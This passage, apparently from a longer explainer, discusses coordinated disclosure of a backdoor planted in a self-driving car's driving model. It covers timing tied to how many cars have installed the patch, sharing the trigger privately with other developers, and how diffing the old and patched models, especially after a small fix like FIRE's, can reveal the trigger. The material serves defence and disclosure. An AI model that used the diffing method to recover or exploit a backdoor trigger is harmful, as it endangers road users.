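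Security researchers usually handle such conflicts through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and they agree on when to publish. NHTSA's voluntary cybersecurity guidance encourages carmakers to have a policy for receiving these reports. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, applies to all kinds of products and services, so it can cover a backdoor in a driving model, but it was not written with trained models in mind. A researcher can often publish soon after a patch for ordinary software is released, but for a driving model the timing should depend on how many cars have installed the repair, and the finder needs that figure from the manufacturer.

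Other developers that use the same labelling firm or checkpoint may need the trigger sooner, since their models could have the same backdoor. The manufacturer can share the trigger with them privately, although each additional company that receives it makes a leak more likely.

The repair can also reveal the trigger. Someone who extracts both the old and the new model from a car can look for images on which their outputs differ most. A small correction like FIRE's would make this easier, because it contains little except the direction in which the trigger shifts the network's activations. A manufacturer that sends out such a stopgap should assume that the trigger may become known before the full repair reaches every car.
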